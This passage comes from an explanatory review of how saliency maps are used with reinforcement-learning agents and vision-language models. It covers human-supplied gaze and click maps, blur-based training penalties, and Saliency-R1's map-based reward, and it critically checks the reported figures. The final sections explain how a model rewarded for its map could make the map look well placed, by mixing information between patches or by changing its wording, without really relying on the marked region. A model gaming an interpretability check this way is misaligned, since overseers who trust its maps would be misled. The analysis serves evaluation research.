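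Maps may have lowered the object score with random moments, which dropped from 1.50 to 0.73. Huber and colleagues tested only whether maps improved the results, and they report p = 0.965 for this score. A test for the opposite effect would have given p of about 0.035. The drop is large, but nobody had planned that test, so the result is only a hint of harm.

The clearest benefit was in people's written descriptions of the agents. Among people shown important moments, these descriptions scored an average of 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without (p = 0.088), mainly because people with maps noticed that the agents relied on the area around Pac-Man. Still, most participants never mentioned the maps when they justified their answers. In a shorter account of the study, Huber and colleagues suggest that moving heat maps are hard to follow. They add that a map for an image classifier only has to identify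 an object, while people viewing a map for a game-playing agent have to work out how that object affects a long-term plan.

### Maps as an extra input

The maps that agents receive as input usually come from people. For *AGIL*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2018) recorded three people's eye movements and key presses while they played eight Atari games. The games advanced only when the player acted, which gave players time to look around. One network learned to predict from the frames where a player would look, and a second learned to predict which keys the player would press. This is imitation learning, in which the agent copies a person instead of learning from rewards.

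The second network has two branches. One receives the frame, and the other receives the frame multiplied by the predicted gaze map, so that everything away from the player's gaze goes dark. These are the results for four of the games:

| Game | Key presses predicted, frame only | With gaze map | Game score, frame only | With gaze map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seaquest | 46.0% | 61.6% | 252 | 789 |
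| Ms. Pac-Man | 54.6% | 70.6% | 1,070 | 1,755 |
| Breakout | 81.5% | 86.2% | 1.6 | 19.9 |
| Freeway | 96.7% | 96.4% | 29.6 | 30.6 |

The gains were largest in games where the player has several things to do at once. In Seaquest, for instance, two identical enemies may be on the screen, and the gaze map suggests which one the player is about to attack. The twelvefold gain in Breakout is less impressive when compared with the best human score, which was 508.

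A program can compute everything in a predicted gaze map from the game's frames. The advantage comes from the eye-tracking data, which the frame-only agent didn't have. Some of it may also come from motion, because the gaze network receives four frames and the movement between them, while the paper describes the other network as receiving the current frame. The extra branch alone doesn't explain the gain, since a similar two-branch network that received a frame blurred outside the area where the player was actually looking predicted only 51.4% of key presses in Seaquest.

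Liang, Thomason and Bıyık (2024), in *ViSaRL*, used clicks instead of gaze. A person clicks on the parts of a frame that matter for a task, such as a drawer handle, and a network learns from a few such frames to produce maps for all the others. Liang and colleagues tried several ways of giving these maps to a simulated robot arm that learned four tasks from rewards:

| Network | Input | Average success |
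|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Frame | 45.5% |
| Convolutional | Map only | 5.0% |
| Convolutional | Frame multiplied by map | 35.5% |
| Convolutional | Frame with map as a fourth channel | 58.5% |
| Transformer | Frame | 47.0% |
| Transformer | Frame, with maps only in pretraining | 57.0% |
| Transformer | Frame and map throughout | 70.5% |

These averages come from the paper's results for the four tasks. The paper gives 65% in the last row, which doesn't match them. Its claim that the fourth channel added more than 10% on every task doesn't hold either, since the gains for opening a faucet and a door were 4 and 6 percentage points. The ranking still makes sense, because the map alone doesn't show the gripper's exact position, and multiplication removes parts of the frame that the arm may need.

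When depth maps, which give the distance to each point, replaced the saliency maps, the transformer did slightly worse than with the frame alone, so an extra input doesn't always help. On a real robot arm, which learned from ten demonstrations per task, saliency maps raised the number of successes from 14 to 27 out of 40. A person had marked only ten frames for each task.

### When the map is wrong or missing

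Neither system needs a person at deployment, because a network supplies the map. If the network fails, the agent gets a bad map or none. The transformer that had maps only in pretraining still did 10 points better than the one that never had them, so some of the benefit can remain after the maps are removed. However, that transformer had learned its tasks without maps. An agent that has learned to rely on a map could do much worse if the map suddenly disappeared.

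*Imitation Learning with Human Eye Gaze via Multi-Objective Prediction* (2021) avoids this risk by training one network to predict both a person's actions and where that person looks, so the network doesn't need a gaze map as input. It completed significantly more tasks than a network trained without gaze.

The evidence on wrong maps is more about the maps' accuracy than about the agents' success. Zhang and colleagues' gaze predictions correlated at 0.478 with the gaze of the person they were trained on, and at 0.387 with other people's. Liang and colleagues tried a network trained to find the most prominent object in ordinary photographs. It reliably marked the robot arm but missed the drawer handle and the goal, which the arm has to find.

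Both designs give some protection because the agent always receives the full frame as well. Marking the whole frame in some training examples, as Alpha-CLIP did with photographs, could also prepare the agent for a missing map. Including some wrong maps could teach it not to rely on maps completely.

### Training an agent to ignore the rest

A map can also change what the agent learns without ever being an input. In EXPAND, a method from Guan, Verma and colleagues (2020), in *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, a trainer watches recorded play, labels actions "good" or "bad", and draws boxes around the objects that matter. An object detector and tracker do part of the drawing. The program then blurs everything outside the boxes:

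f(s) = s ⊙ M + blurred s ⊙ (1 − M)

M is 1 inside the boxes and 0 outside. (The paper's formula swaps the two parts, which would blur the marked objects, but its text and example show that the blur belongs outside the boxes.) The program makes several copies of each frame with different amounts of blur.

The agent learns from the game's rewards and from two further penalties. One applies when its Q-values disagree with the trainer's labels, in the original frame or a blurred copy. If the trainer calls "left" good but its Q-value is 3 and that of "right" is 5, the penalty is 2. The other applies when blurring the background changes the Q-values:

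penalty = average of |Q(s, a) − Q(f(s), a)| over all blurred copies and actions

Guan and colleagues tested EXPAND on a simple taxi game and four Atari games, and reported that it needed over 30% fewer human labels. The penalty acts on the agent's output, not on a saliency map, so the agent can lower it only by depending less on details outside the boxes. The agent can still use anything there that blurring doesn't remove, such as the background's overall colour. If the trainer forgets to mark something important, the agent learns to ignore it.

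Bertoin, Zouitine and colleagues (2022), in *Look where you look! Saliency-guided Q-networks for generalization in visual Reinforcement Learning*, do without the trainer. The agent's own guided backpropagation map selects the highest-scoring pixels, and the program sets the rest to zero. Training then adds this penalty, where M is the mask of selected pixels:

penalty = (Q(s, a) − Q(s ⊙ M, a))²

The agent also has to predict the mask from an altered copy of the frame, for example one with different colours. This encourages it to recognise the same important pixels when the surroundings change.

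The method can reinforce errors in its early maps. If those maps mark the background, the penalty trains the agent to base its Q-values on the background, and only the game's rewards counteract this. Bertoin and colleagues acknowledge that they assume the first maps are reasonably good. That is a large assumption for guided backpropagation, whose maps can show an image's outlines regardless of what the network has learned. The mask's shape could also carry information about the Q-value, just as it can carry information about an image's class.

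Even so, the method did better than earlier ones on a benchmark that changes the scene after training. This is more convincing than a tidy saliency map, because an agent that relied on the old background should fail when it changes.

### Rewarding a model for its map

In *Saliency-R1*, Gong, Hu and colleagues (2026) make the saliency map part of the reward. Their models write out their reasoning before answering questions about images, and people have drawn a box around the part of each image that matters. For every word it writes, a transformer adds up contributions from earlier positions, including the image patches. They use the patches' direct contributions as the map, with negative values removed. To trace the path from the image through the reasoning to the answer, they multiply attention weights, as attention rollout does.

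The reward has three parts:

reward = correct answer (0 or 1) + correct format (0 or 1) + share of the map inside the box

The program generates eight answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. Two correct answers with 20% and 50% of their maps inside the box would get 2.2 and 2.5, so training favours the second. These are the results for the larger of two models, with seven billion weights:

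| Training | Share of map inside the box | Highest score inside the box |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 19.3% | 24.5% |
| Worked examples of reasoning | 23.7% | 29.0% |
| Rewards for answer and format only | 25.3% | 32.6% |
| All three rewards | 30.1% | 38.6% |

Adding the map reward to the other two also raised average accuracy on nine sets of questions by 1.5%. With the map reward alone, accuracy was only 0.6% lower than with all three. The map reward therefore seems to change how the model answers as well as how its maps look.

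But a better map doesn't prove that the model now relies on the region inside the box. Suppose a model's output is o + b, where o comes from the object and b from the background. A map of direct contributions marks both. Now suppose an earlier layer copies b to the object's position, and the output is computed from the sum there. The output is the same for every image, but the map marks only the object. Transformers routinely mix information between patches in this way, and rewarding the map during training favors models that do so. Heo and colleagues manipulated classifiers so that their maps changed greatly while their accuracy barely changed.

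The model could also earn the reward by changing its wording, since each word has its own map. Gong and colleagues note that its reasoning became shorter and more to the point, which may concentrate the map without changing what information the model uses from the image.

They tested the map's faithfulness by deleting the pixels it ranked highest, and the map did as well as or better than those from most other methods. However, they ran that test on a model that hadn't yet been trained on the map. Twelve volunteers also rated the trained model's maps higher, at 4.5 out of 5 compared with 3.6, but they were judging whether the maps looked relevant.

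A further experiment tests reliance more directly. Gong and colleagues added noise to the image inside or outside the box and measured accuracy. The table assigns their figures to the conditions on the assumption that stronger noise does more harm, with the fall from the clean image in brackets:

| Noise | Original model | Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 74.4% |
| Weaker, inside the box | 60.8% (10.0) | 58.0% (16.4) |
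| Weaker, outside the box | 63.9% (6.9) | 66.4% (8.0) |
| Stronger, inside the box | 50.5% (20.3) | 48.9% (25.5) |
| Stronger, outside the box | 55.4% (15.4) | 59.0% (15.4) |

Noise inside the box hurt the trained model more than the original, so the trained model probably relies more on the marked region. Noise outside the box reduced its accuracy by as much as the original model's or slightly more, although Gong and colleagues write that this noise hurt the trained model less. There is no sign that the trained model had stopped using the background.

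The comparison also can't show that the map reward caused the change, because the trained model had also learned from worked examples and the other two rewards. A fairer comparison would be with the model that had the same training except for the map reward.
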